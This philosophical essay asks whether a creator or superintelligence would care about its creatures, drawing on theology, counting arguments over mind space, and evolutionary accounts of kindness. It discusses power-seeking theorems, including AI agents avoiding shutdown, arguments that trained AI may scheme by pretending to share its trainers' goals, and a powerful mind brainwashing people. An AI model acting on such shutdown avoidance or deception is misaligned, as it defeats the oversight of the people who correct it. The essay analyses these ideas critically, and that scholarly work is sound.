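*What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 essay from Oxford University Press, contrasts Hume's view of desire with Immanuel Kant's. On the Kantian view, as the essay presents it, some things are worth wanting and others are not, so the desires of rational beings will converge as they learn more. The essay suggests one way this might happen. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because it is useful for almost any goal. A superintelligence trying to understand the universe completely might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and might then freely abandon its earlier goals.

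A reader commenting on the essay objects that this is not Kant's view. According to the reader, Kantians think the moral law is a purely formal principle that any agent is committed to just by acting, and it does not direct anyone towards a particular end. If so, even perfect Kantians could still want different things.

The essay also warns against assuming that superintelligent minds, if they did converge, would converge on caring about us, and this matters more for the question of a creator. They might discover a God to whom human beings are irrelevant, and machines built to be friendly might reluctantly set us aside for some higher purpose. Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths, but it does not specify what they are. To conclude that a creator who knows and follows them cares about its creatures, we must also assume that these truths give the creatures' welfare some importance.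 Most people, including Swinburne and Mawson, do assume this, but it is a further premise.

A more direct version of the argument concerns AI. A machine clever enough to take over the world would have to know a great deal of mathematics, which nobody learns by looking at physical objects. If it can discover mathematical truths, it would be odd if it could not discover moral ones. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, but it also gave them a general ability to reason, which they have used to question their instincts. If Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad the pain is. A paperclip maximizer would similarly come to see that pleasure is worth having and that paperclips are not.

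Parfit's man is a poor example for this purpose, though, because he has no false beliefs to correct. He knows that the pain will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, and that he will be the one who feels it. If his attitude is irrational, the fault is in what he cares about. More intelligence would help him find contradictions in his views, but there may be none. In mathematics, by contrast, many mistakes lead to contradictions that a careful reasoner will eventually notice. A mind that began with strange values and reasoned flawlessly might end up with the same values, made more consistent. A moral realist can accept this and hold that finding moral truth depends on one's starting point as well as on how well one reasons.

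Defenders of the argument answer that good reasoning does more than make our existing views consistent, and that by reflecting we sometimes simply grasp whether something is worth wanting. I doubt we know enough about how people do this to say whether an arbitrary mind could do it too. This difficulty doesn't arise for the God of theism, who by definition knows every truth, including any moral truths that intelligence alone could not find.

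### Minds that know and do not care

The philosopher Wes Morriston, to whom Mawson was replying, does not accept that unlimited power brings goodness with it. He imagines a being called D, who is like God in everything except moral character. D can easily choose to torture children, but he cannot choose to produce anything good, such as a sunset or a baby's smile, unless some greater evil requires it. Morriston says we would not call D omnipotent, because there is so much he cannot choose. But a God who cannot choose evil is equally limited. The most powerful being could choose either good or evil, so its power would not determine whether it was good.

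Mawson replies that the two cases differ. The only things God cannot do are things there is most reason not to do, and being unable to act unreasonably is not a weakness. D, however, cannot do some things that are well worth doing. This seems right if moral reasons are reasons for every mind, whatever it wants. If they are not, D may have no reason to make sunsets, and his inability to make them would be like God's inability to torture. Mawson says that all sides in the dispute accept moral reasons as genuine. That is a fair assumption in his dispute with Morriston, but someone who began with paperclip maximizers would not accept that moral reasons are reasons for every mind.

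Swinburne treats power a little differently. His *Response to Papers Critiquing “God’s Moral Goodness”* (2023) says that God's omnipotence gives him a potential to do evil that he can never realise. Mawson holds that an ability one cannot exercise is not an ability, so he would say that God lacks the ability to do evil.

Morriston has some sympathy for these arguments. In *The Evidential Argument from Goodness* (2004), he called it a mistake to think that unlimited power and knowledge rule out malevolence, but he did not examine Swinburne's derivation, noting only that it relied on assumptions about the nature of moral truth. In a note to *Skeptical Demonism* (2014), he offered his own argument, which he found promising. Suppose it is necessarily true that, other things being equal, one ought to promote the welfare of others. An all-knowing being would know this. If even a modest form of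 internalism is true, the being would then have at least some inclination to help its creatures. A perfectly malicious demon has no such inclination, so it cannot be all-knowing. Morriston adds that the same argument might rule out a completely indifferent creator.

That conclusion is cautious, and I think it is about as much as internalism can support without other premises. It excludes a creator with no inclination to help, but not one whose slight inclination is always outweighed by an enormous desire for something else. Such a creator might just count as benevolent, but its creatures would rarely notice unless helping them barely interfered with what it wanted more.

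A commenter on the blog exapologist answers Morriston with an imaginary alien called Z. A doomsday cult builds Z to destroy the cult's own civilisation. Z does so, makes itself far more intelligent, and sets off to find other civilisations. It enjoys wiping them out more than anything else, and it also likes torturing creatures less intelligent than itself. If somebody tells Z that it has a moral obligation to promote the welfare of others, Z can reason that either this is false, or it is true and fulfilling the obligation would be irrational given what Z wants. Either way, it does not care. The commenter also allows that Z, having no moral sense, may not be a moral agent, in which case it has no obligations to know about.

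Z certainly seems possible, but an internalist can say that Z does not believe it ought to help anyone. It only knows which acts other beings call right, much as a person with no sense of humour could learn which jokes make people laugh. Swinburne's claim about the concept of moral goodness would support this reply, since on that claim a mind that no moral judgement could move would lack the concept. If so, Z has failed to grasp a truth, so it is not all-knowing and is no counterexample to an argument about all-knowing minds. The commenter insists that an omniscient Z would be just as unmoved, but that denies internalism. We cannot test it by imagining Z, because the two sides will describe what they imagine differently.

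But the internalist's reply makes it easier to believe that a powerful mind could lack moral knowledge. If a mind must be open to moral motivation before it can have a moral belief, intelligence does not automatically bring moral belief. Z can know all the physics and psychology it needs to destroy a civilisation and still have no moral beliefs. This is close to Bostrom's point that an intelligent mind might never acquire the motivating beliefs. The Oxford University Press essay describes a similar case, a "myopic machine" that is superbly efficient at getting what it wants but has none of the conscious goals or values that Kant's argument is about.

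### Whether human morality applies to a creator

In *God is Not Best-Acting*, Murphy (2022), a theist who believes that God is absolutely perfect, objects to Swinburne's argument on grounds that sceptics about God seldom use. He agrees that if there were truths about what it would be morally best for God to do, God would know them and the argument would succeed, but he thinks there are no such truths.

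Murphy's case rests on the difference between two sorts of reason. You must act on a requiring reason unless you have a reason not to. A justifying reason makes an action sensible without making it required. A free concert ticket makes it reasonable to go, but someone who stays at home needs no excuse. Murphy holds that the good of creatures gives God only justifying reasons, so God can rationally act for their sake but needs no reason to refrain. We therefore cannot predict that God will promote any particular creature's good or prevent any particular harm, although Murphy also holds that God never intends evil, either as an end or as a means.

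To show that God lacks requiring reasons, Murphy goes through the main explanations of why human beings have to look after one another. Hobbesian explanations appeal to people's vulnerability and dependence on each other. Humean ones appeal to feelings that people happen to have but that a rational mind could lack. The Kantian explanations he finds plausible start from the fact that each of us is only one person among others. Aristotelian ones appeal to what makes a good human being. None of this is true of God. Murphy thinks Swinburne's best remaining option is to say that rational creatures have a value in themselves that gives every possible rational agent a reason to help them. He calls this contentious in general and finds it especially implausible for God, because God is the source of whatever goodness creatures have, and it would be strange if that goodness placed demands on its source.

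Swinburne replies that the same very general moral principles apply to God and to people, although what they require depends on how much power, knowledge and freedom someone has. He adds that "moral goodness" gets its meaning from examples, and that promoting the well-being of creatures is one of them. John Stuart Mill made a similar complaint in 1865, asking what people can mean by calling God good if they do not mean the goodness they know. This is a good reason not to call an uncaring creator morally good, but it does not show that the creator would care. Murphy could accept the point and stop calling the creator morally good.

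Murphy's strongest point applies only to a creator that is the source of all value. A scientist who simulates conscious people is not the reason their pain is bad, just as parents are not the reason their children's suffering is bad. She is also one person among others, including the people in her simulation. If she is human, she has human feelings too. Only the Hobbesian explanation fails for her, since the people in the simulation cannot hurt her. So her obligations to her creatures are in some ways clearer than God's would be. She is also much less likely than God to know all her obligations or to be free of temptations to ignore them.

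### From an unlimited mind to a merely superhuman one

Almost every step in the argument from knowledge to goodness requires a creator that knows everything or can do anything. A creator that knows nearly everything may have missed the moral truths, and one that can do nearly anything may still have to choose between its own purposes and its creatures' welfare. Mawson likewise says that the ability to do wrong can be a real power for limited beings, because doing wrong is sometimes the best way they can see to get something they want. He thinks doing wrong for this reason would still be an error if theism is true, because nobody can be happy in the end without a good relationship with God. A simulator who had never heard of God, or who correctly believed there was none, would not be making that error.

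Barta (2023), in *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, compares an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God with a machine that is as capable, as knowledgeable and as closely aligned with human values as a physical machine can be. He thinks theologians can always find a way to make the divine attributes fit together, because nothing physical constrains them. But engineers who try to maximize several things at once usually reach a point where getting more of one means accepting less of another. Barta thinks we should expect this of capability and goodness unless someone proves otherwise.

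He suggests several ways the conflict might arise. A mind might learn so much that it concluded there were no moral truths, and then suspend its moral impulses. It might become so powerful that it came to see morality as a code for weak beings of roughly equal strength, which no longer applied to it. The first possibility reverses Swinburne's derivation, because if moral realism is false, an all-knowing mind would know this, and the truths that were supposed to make it good would not exist.

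Barta's general argument is less convincing than these examples. Two aims can conflict at the limit of what is possible without conflicting much before it. Barta himself notes that engineers can make materials very pure but never totally pure. Similarly, the most capable machine that physics allows might be almost perfectly good. His argument gives us some reason to doubt that a physical mind could have every perfection at once, but it falls well short of showing that such a mind would be indifferent.

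A greater difficulty for superhuman minds is that scarcity may not go away as they become more powerful. The argument would work for a simulator with ample resources and a modest aim, such as finding out how a certain war might have ended. Once she had her answer, even a faint moral motive would be enough for her to use the rest of her computing power to make the people in the simulation happy. But suppose she wants to run as many simulated wars as possible. However large her computer is, any part she uses to relieve suffering is a part she could have used to run another war.

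## From possible minds to probable minds

A mind with limited knowledge and power could be very intelligent and still care nothing for its creatures. This possibility alone does not make a kind creator unlikely. At step 3 of the argument, the sceptic also claims that benevolent minds are a very small part of mind space, so an unknown mind is probably not benevolent. Whether that claim is true, or even meaningful, depends on how much weight we give each possible mind.

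The Arbital article *Mind design space is wide* gives the usual picture of how large mind space is. If designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs, a number with about 301 million digits. Like Yudkowsky's version with a trillion bits, this is a good reason to distrust any claim about every possible mind, but it doesn't establish what share of them are kind. If a single choice determined whether a mind cared about its creatures, half of all designs would be kind. If kindness required 30 of the choices to go one particular way, only about one design in a billion would be kind. That would still leave an enormous number of kind designs, because dividing by a billion removes only about nine of the 301 million digits.

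According to the article, most minds may share some property, but if we dislike that property we could look for an unusual design without it. This helps someone who is choosing a design, but creatures do not choose their creator, so they need to know what a typical one would be like.

### Three measures

Three measures are worth comparing, and one example will do for all of them. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

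For any indifferent mind, such as one that only wants to count sand, we can imagine a twin that is the same except that it also gives some weight to the welfare of the creatures it makes. We assume that every benevolent mind is the twin of some indifferent one, and that describing the twin takes 30 more bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. We can leave malevolent minds aside, since a wish to hurt creatures would probably take about as many extra bits as a wish to help them.

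**Equal weight.** The simplest measure gives every design the same weight. Each indifferent mind has one benevolent twin, so half of all minds are benevolent. But that fraction depends on what we count as one design. Suppose a mind consists of a fixed number of on-off settings, and the sand counter ignores 30 of them. Its twin uses those 30 settings to store its concern for its creatures, so they must be in one particular arrangement. About a billion arrangements then produce the sand counter, but only one produces its twin. If we count arrangements instead of sets of goals, about one mind in a billion is benevolent.

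Equal weighting also fails if there is no limit to how complicated a mind can be. There would be infinitely many designs, and equal probabilities for infinitely many things add up to either zero or infinity. Yudkowsky's limit of a trillion bits avoids this problem, but it makes what a typical mind is like depend on where we happened to put the limit. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions, so just over half of all descriptions within the limit use the full trillion bits.

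**Weight by simplicity.** Another measure halves a design's weight for each extra bit in its description, so a design that takes *n* bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Gyges points out in *Counting Arguments and AI* that the ideal agent AIXI weighs its hypotheses about the world this way. The twin's 30 extra bits divide its weight by 2³⁰, so about one mind in a billion is benevolent. The result depends heavily on the number of extra bits. With 3, one mind in nine would be benevolent, and with 300, about one in 2 × 10⁹⁰ would be.

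The number of bits depends in turn on the language of the description. In a language with a short word for welfare and no word for sand, the kind mind might have the shorter description. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes a description's length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could easily be more than 30 bits. If we choose a language that gives short descriptions to likely things, then calling something simple is only another way of calling it likely, as Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024).

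**Weight by origin.** The remaining measure asks which processes produce minds, and how often each of them produces a kind one:

P(benevolent) = Σ P(origin) × P(benevolent | origin)

To find the probability that an arbitrary mind is benevolent, we multiply the probability of each origin by the chance that a mind with that origin is benevolent, and add up the results. Suppose one mind in five has makers who want it to be benevolent, and they succeed half the time. The other four in five come from processes that produce a benevolent mind one time in a billion. The first group contributes 1/5 × 1/2, or 10 per cent, and the second contributes less than a billionth.

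| Measure | Share of minds that are benevolent |
|---|---|
| Equal weight for each set of goals | 1 in 2 |
| Equal weight for each arrangement of settings | about 1 in a billion |
| Half the weight for each extra bit | about 1 in a billion |
| Weight by origin, with the makers described above | about 1 in 10 |

If there is a creator, its character depends on the process that produced it, or on its own nature if nothing did. Counting possible designs or measuring their simplicity gives at best a guess about that process or nature. Simplicity may be a reasonable guide for some processes. Bostrom thinks an AI that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with humanlike values, and if he is right, careless builders would produce more sand counters. But his claim is about what builders find difficult, and it could be true however many kinds of mind are possible.

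### How small a target kindness is

Many people who worry about AI would say that 30 bits is far too few. Yudkowsky has long argued that human value is complex and fragile. The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* defines complexity as high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that could fully describe our values would be long. Value is fragile, on this view, because losing even a small part of it could lead to results that most of us would find unacceptable, much as one wrong digit in a friend's phone number connects you to a stranger. A mind with every human value except the love of novelty might fill the future with people repeating one perfect experience for ever.

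LessWrong's version of *Complexity of value* concludes that a random artificial mind is highly unlikely to maximize human values. This follows if we weigh minds by simplicity, because each extra bit in the description of our values halves the weight of a mind that has them. But a creator can be benevolent without having all our values. It could have no sense of humour, no interest in fairness and no appreciation of music, and still care whether its creatures suffer. The fragility of value is mostly a worry about a mind that remakes everything to suit values slightly different from ours. Such a mind might make a dreadful world without being indifferent to the people in it.

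Yudkowsky called it a fool's errand to name the human qualities that matter most, but he tried in *In Praise of Boredom*, and his top three were sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He thinks we might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three.

Some alignment researchers think an even more modest goal would be enough. An AI might care very slightly about whatever weaker beings exist, as people do. Humanity seems willing to spend more than a millionth of its resources on protecting such beings, though cows get only a small part of that. If a superintelligence spent even a trillionth of its resources on giving existing people what they want, they could all have long and happy lives.

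Other researchers reply that even a tiny amount of concern must be for the right thing. The AI must pick out the right beings and have a sensible idea of what they want, and it may have other desires about them that matter more to it. A creator might decide that hearts want to beat, and devote its trillionth to keeping them beating in jars. This is a fair warning, but it does not show that the right sort of concern takes many bits to describe. A mind able to design conscious creatures would presumably already know a good deal about what helps and harms them, so its goal would only have to refer to something it already understood.

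Suppose such a mind has a billion concepts. Picking out any one of them takes about 30 bits, whether it is welfare or paperclips, so concern for welfare need not be rarer than concern for paperclips. But a mind that cares about one concept picked at random has only a one in a billion chance of caring about welfare, while a mind that cares about a million random concepts has a one in a thousand chance. The rarity of benevolence therefore depends partly on whether minds tend to want one thing or many.

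### What theorems about random goals prove

A few researchers have tried to prove what agents with random goals would do. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states. Each state gives the agent some reward, and the rewards represent its goal. Turner and colleagues take a goal, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and ask what the agent should do in each case.

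As a simplified example, suppose an agent has four possible outcomes, one of which is being switched off. The outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to it, in some order. Being switched off is best in only six of the 24 possible orders, so the agent should avoid it in the other 18. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves a result of this kind for a small test environment, where avoiding shutdown is best for at least three-quarters of the shuffled versions of any goal. In Pac-Man, where a player who stays alive can reach thousands of outcomes, perhaps only one goal in a million would make it best to die immediately.

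Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and calculate it by averaging over those goals. If we draw the reward for each state at random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2, while an agent that can choose the better of two states can expect 2/3 and so has more power.

These theorems hold for the shuffled versions of any goal, but they still rely on a measure. "Most" here means that at least as many shuffled versions support the result as go against it, with each version counting equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and add that some versions may be more likely than others in practice. Their calculation of power also depends on which goals are likely. If we are certain that an agent wants only to be switched off, being switched off gives it the most power by this calculation.

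Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how easy it is to change the result of such a count. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most versions of a goal favour going there. If we object that an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly, we can no longer predict what it will do by counting states, which is how we predicted that it would avoid being switched off.

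Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an agent by shuffling its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped these values, he would prefer to rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one, because his values came from how he developed, and that process did not shuffle them.

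Even if most minds seek power, this does not make them unkind. Thorstad points out that an agent that wanted to benefit humanity or save the whales would also try to put itself in a better position to do so. To learn anything about a creator's kindness, we need to ask how a mind with random desires would treat the creatures it made.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow does this by imagining Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, and assigning probabilities to how much she values each complete way the world could go. He counts her desires as randomly sampled if these probabilities meet three conditions. First, the amount we expect her to value a world is the same for every world. Second, she is as likely to value a world more than we expect by a given amount as to value it less by that amount. Third, learning how much she values some worlds doesn't change the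 probabilities for the others. Gallow proves that, under these conditions, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two options we offer her.

Suppose Sia has made some creatures and must now either end a plague among them or let it continue. On Gallow's assumptions, she is as likely to end it as not. She is almost never indifferent between two worlds, because two values drawn at random from a continuous range are almost never equal. But she isn't benevolent either. If she ends the plague, she does so because she happens to prefer the particular world that results, which gives us no reason to expect her to end the next one.

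These random desires are a vast list of unrelated likes and dislikes, but a random goal weighted by simplicity will probably be a short rule, such as one about counting sand. Sia's creatures would also do worse if she had more options. Suppose she could bring about any of a million worlds for certain, and we drew her values for all of them from the same distribution. Each world would then have an equal chance of being her favourite. If her creatures flourished in only ten of them, their chance of flourishing would be one in 100,000, a figure we get by counting worlds instead of the minds we counted before.

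Gallow finds some biases in Sia's choices. She tends to favour options that leave less to chance. In one of his examples, her chances of choosing each of three options are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. In many decisions, she is also more likely than not to preserve her own desires, as Bostrom predicted. And she prefers options that leave her more choices later. If we offer her a different prize each day until she takes one, she will probably refuse the first, because she might like one of the many others better.

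This last bias differs from a desire to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Other things being equal, she will probably play, because playing may lead to more choices. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

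Some readers object that real minds probably value similar worlds similarly, so we should not treat Sia's desires about different worlds as unrelated. They also point out that comparing two plans can't show whether most of the best plans begin the same way, for example by improving technology. These objections are sound, and they show how much the results depend on Gallow's measure. For example, a mind that valued similar worlds similarly and had once ended a plague would be more likely to end another.

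### The case against counting

Belrose and Pope object to any inference from "there are more minds of this kind" to "a mind is likely to be of this kind". They are answering an argument, discussed by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that training will probably produce an AI that schemes, meaning one that pretends to share its trainers' goals while secretly pursuing others. According to this argument, there are more possible schemers than honest AIs because a schemer could have all sorts of goals, whereas an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training.

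Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot learn arithmetic. One experiment trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A rule could fit all 992 examples while giving any answers to the other pairs. The number of such rules has more than 430 million digits, and the share that get even half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to calculate. Yet the network learned to add pairs it had not seen. Bad networks are also possible, since other researchers deliberately trained some that did almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These were often quite similar to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

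Belrose and Pope think the mistake is to rely on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. It works for dice only because people make dice to be fair. Even then, it fails if we apply it to every angle a die could land at, since dice almost never land on a corner. And if we divide the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives any event a 50 per cent chance.

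Belrose and Pope also doubt that we can count an AI's goals separately from its behaviour. Counting them would make more sense if a mind had a slot for its goal that training filled. They think a trained network is more likely to have a collection of habits that different situations bring out, and that its "goal" is just our way of summarising what it does. That may be true of networks, but nobody knows whether the maker of a universe would have a mind like that.

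Several commenters on the essay answer that the argument about arithmetic relies on counting the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's internal settings, and far more arrangements of those settings produce a simple rule than any particular complicated one. If we count arrangements, we should therefore expect the network to learn to add. The same effect gave the sand counter a billion versions and its kind twin only one. Another commenter asks what the counting adds once we weigh goals by simplicity. The reply is that we always need some measure, and that most goals are unlike ours on every reasonable one.

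*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses an old puzzle, Bertrand's paradox, to show the problem with talking about a "random" mind. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? If we choose its two ends at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. The question has no single answer until we specify how to choose the chord.

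A commenter on that post doubts that this helps the optimist, because friendly goals will have a tiny share on almost any measure unless we build specific information into the measure. The post's author calls this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replies that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Most would produce blobs of brain. But a selection process can produce legs without much difficulty, and we don't know how hard it is for one to produce kindness.

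The commenter also asks whether we should be equally unsure that a superintelligence will spend its time building anime cat-girls, and offers to bet at odds of 999,999 to 1 that a goal drawn at random, with shorter ones more likely, would not be this one. It does seem absurd to give such a specific goal a probability of one half just because we know nothing about it. Likewise, not knowing how a creator came to be is no reason to think it has an even chance of being kind. But we can dismiss kindness in the same way only if it is as arbitrary as building cat-girls. Like legs, it could be rare among possible designs and common among real ones.

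Gyges compares the argument about minds to a creationist argument against evolution. Creationists calculate that the chance of a working protein coming together at random is about one in 10⁷⁷, and conclude that someone must have designed it. Gyges replies that this is like saying nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Evolution proceeds in small steps and keeps what works. It would be very unlikely to produce the protein for seeing green from scratch, but the protein for seeing red is about 96 per cent similar and needs only a few changes. Today's AI developers likewise start from human writing and earlier AI systems, so they are searching only a small region of mind space.

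The creationist counts possible proteins to argue that a creator exists, and the sceptic counts possible minds to argue that the creator is probably not kind. Neither conclusion follows without some account of how the proteins or minds come about. Gyges can offer one for AI, because we know roughly how people build it. We have no account of how a universe-maker would come about, so his objection removes a reason to expect indifference but provides none to expect kindness.

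Other critics call the sceptic's reasoning the "random potshot" version of the orthogonality thesis, because it treats making a mind as firing blindly into mind space. In one thought experiment used to defend it, a powerful AI will choose the Earth's constitution at random from every meaningful constitution of 10,000 words. Most of us would be frightened, which suggests that most possible constitutions are bad. The critics reply that "random" can mean either that nobody has settled the outcome yet or that every possibility is equally likely. We may not know what a real constitutional assembly will write, but it is not equally likely to write every possible text.

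### Predicting motives without counting

Bostrom's three methods for predicting what a superintelligence will want, mentioned earlier in connection with instrumental goals, don't require counting possible minds. Two of them rely on knowing where the particular mind came from.

Knowing what a mind's designers wanted helps us predict its behavior only if they were competent enough to give it a stable goal. If they were, we can expect it to pursue that goal, and to do so more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. A mind copied from a human brain may keep some human motives even after becoming superintelligent, though the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. If we know nothing about a mind's origin, we can still ask what would be useful to it whatever it wanted. This works better for more intelligent minds, because they are more likely to notice what is useful.

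We can fill in the formula for weighing minds by origin if we know about their designers or templates. A simulator may have had makers or human ancestors, so we can ask what they were like. The God of theism had neither, and an all-powerful being has little need for means to its ends, so none of Bostrom's methods reveals much about it. Theists have to rely on an argument like Swinburne's, which derives God's goodness from unlimited knowledge and power. That argument doesn't depend on the proportion of kind minds in mind space.

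We do not know whether a minimal designer had an origin at all. Suppose we think there is a 1 per cent chance that it came from something that tends to produce kindness, such as kind makers or a social species, and that half the minds with such an origin are kind. The probability of benevolence is then at least 0.5 per cent, or one in 200. That is low, but it is five million times higher than one in a billion. To defend the smaller figure, the sceptic would have to be almost certain that the creator had no such origin, and the size of mind space is no evidence about that.

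## Whether kindness needs a humanlike origin

The sceptic can reply that we know where human kindness came from, and that the maker of a universe would not share that origin. This is step 4 of the argument, and it combines the claim that human kindness has a particular evolutionary cause with the claim that nothing else could produce kindness. Biologists have good evidence for the first claim, but the second does not follow from it. Natural diamonds, for example, form under enormous pressure deep in the Earth, but factories can also make diamonds.

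A more cautious sceptic would say only that other causes of kindness are rare, so a mind without a history like ours is probably not kind. To judge this, we need to know which parts of our history made us kind, and whether anything similar could have affected a creator.

### How evolution produced care

An animal's motive for kindness is different from the reason that kindness helped its genes to spread. Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives the example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry because it dislikes the taste. This protects the animal from poisonous fruit, even though it knows nothing about poison. Similarly, a mother can love her baby without knowing anything about genes. For each cause of kindness, we can therefore ask whether natural selection would favour helping creatures that the helper made and does not depend on, and if not, whether the motive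 might extend to them anyway.

Many infants die without help, so parents who notice what their young need will raise more of them. *Caring animals and care ethics* cites biologists who think empathy evolved largely for this reason and is probably as old as mammals and birds. Pigs, mice, geese and chickens all show signs of becoming distressed when others of their kind are. But *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* explains that selection favours caring for present offspring only when it does more for a parent's lifetime reproduction than other uses of its time and energy. Fathers help care for young in only 3 to 5 per cent of mammal species.

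A parent is the closest thing in nature to a creator, since it brings a helpless being into existence and may get nothing back. But natural selection favours parental care because the young carry the parent's genes, and a universe-maker's creatures would not carry its genes. Making something also doesn't guarantee caring about it. *Deep atheism and AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2024) mentions a mother crab that stands in a pile of her own young and eats them.

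In people, at least, the motive to care for offspring extends well beyond offspring. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* describes a theory that empathy for helpless offspring spread to other group members during primate evolution. People are also especially ready to help adults who look babyish. A creator with parental feelings might therefore have them for its creatures, provided they seemed helpless to it.

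Kin selection extends the explanation to other relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping will spread if

rb > c

Here c is how much helping reduces the helper's reproduction, and b is how much it increases the recipient's. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines the relatedness r as the probability that a gene variant taken from the helper is identical by descent to the one at the same place in the recipient's genome.

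Suppose a bird gives up one chick to help another bird raise three extra chicks. If the two birds are full siblings, their relatedness r is 1/2, so rb is 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1, and selection favours helping. If they are cousins, r is 1/8 and rb is only 0.375, so selection works against it. If they are unrelated, r is zero and no benefit is large enough. Real birds do make such sacrifices. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, found that long-tailed tits that help care for others' young reduce their own chances of survival.

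A simulator shares no genes with the people in its simulation, and God has no genes at all. Biologists also use a more general version of Hamilton's rule. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that in this version, relatedness (r) can be above zero even between animals that are not kin. But this version still describes how traits spread through a population under natural selection, so it does not apply to a creator outside any such population.

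Kin selection does not always produce kindness. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives the example of sterile worker ants, which pass on the genes they share with their queen by helping her. Few people would conclude from this help that the ants feel affection for her.

The biologist Robert Trivers explained that natural selection may favour helping non-relatives if they later return the favour. Suppose I lose 1 by helping you and would gain 3 if you helped me. If you reliably return favours, helping you is worthwhile as long as there is more than a one in three chance that you will get the opportunity. Reciprocity is an unpromising source of kindness in a creator, because God needs nothing and the people in a simulation have very little to offer whoever runs it.

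Reputation can also make helping worthwhile, because an individual who helps is more likely to receive help from others. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* describes this as one of five mechanisms for cooperation proposed by the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak. Two others are kinship and returned favours. In the remaining two, clusters of cooperators do better than selfish neighbours, and groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. A solitary creator has no audience, neighbours or rivals, so it would have none of these reasons to be kind. Reputation could still matter to a simulator, which might have colleagues who disapprove of cruelty.

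Concern may arise without any evolutionary benefit to the helper. *The complexity of understanding others as the evolutionary origin of empathy* describes a model in which an observer works out what another animal is going through by using circuits that would be active if it were in the same position. The observer may then feel some of the other's distress and help, even when helping brings it no advantage, because it fails to suppress the response. A creator that understood pain in this way might come to care about its creatures without having relatives or rivals. But it might instead understand pain without feeling any of it. And if it felt their distress but only wanted to relieve its own, it could stop observing them instead of helping.

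### Whether kind motives survive great power

People evolved among others of roughly equal power, whereas a creator has almost complete power over its creatures. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) considers what would happen if a very powerful AI had human social instincts. He traces much of human kindness to two innate rewards. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to be well thought of, and it develops into pride in being honest or helpful.

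Byrnes argues with himself about whether the desire for approval would restrain a mind that nobody could challenge. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A mind far more capable than everyone around it would have no reason to imagine this. If it still wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it. But people sometimes care how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character, so pride does not always need a real audience.

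People can feel sympathy when no one is watching, but something has to trigger it. Byrnes thinks people are born with ways of recognising one another, by faces, gaits, the sound of speech and soft touch. These reliably make us care about our families but not about bacteria, and people differ over flies. A simulator with ordinary human sympathy might feel none for us if they saw us only as columns of numbers.

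### Aliens, machines and mammals

Bostrom thinks an evolved alien would probably share some of our motives but an artificial mind need not share any, which fits this account of evolution. Any species with helpless young has some use for parental care, and any species that lives in groups has some use for cooperation. But the social motives Bostrom would expect in an alien include loyalty to its own group, which could make it treat outsiders worse. In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, which Carlsmith retells, humans meet aliens who eat their own children. The children suffer, but the aliens have thought about the practice and approve of it, and their word for "good" means "to eat children". The story is fiction, but natural selection does not require parents to keep every child alive.

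The other half of the ranking concerns what an artificial mind need not care about, but it doesn't establish how often such minds would care about those things.

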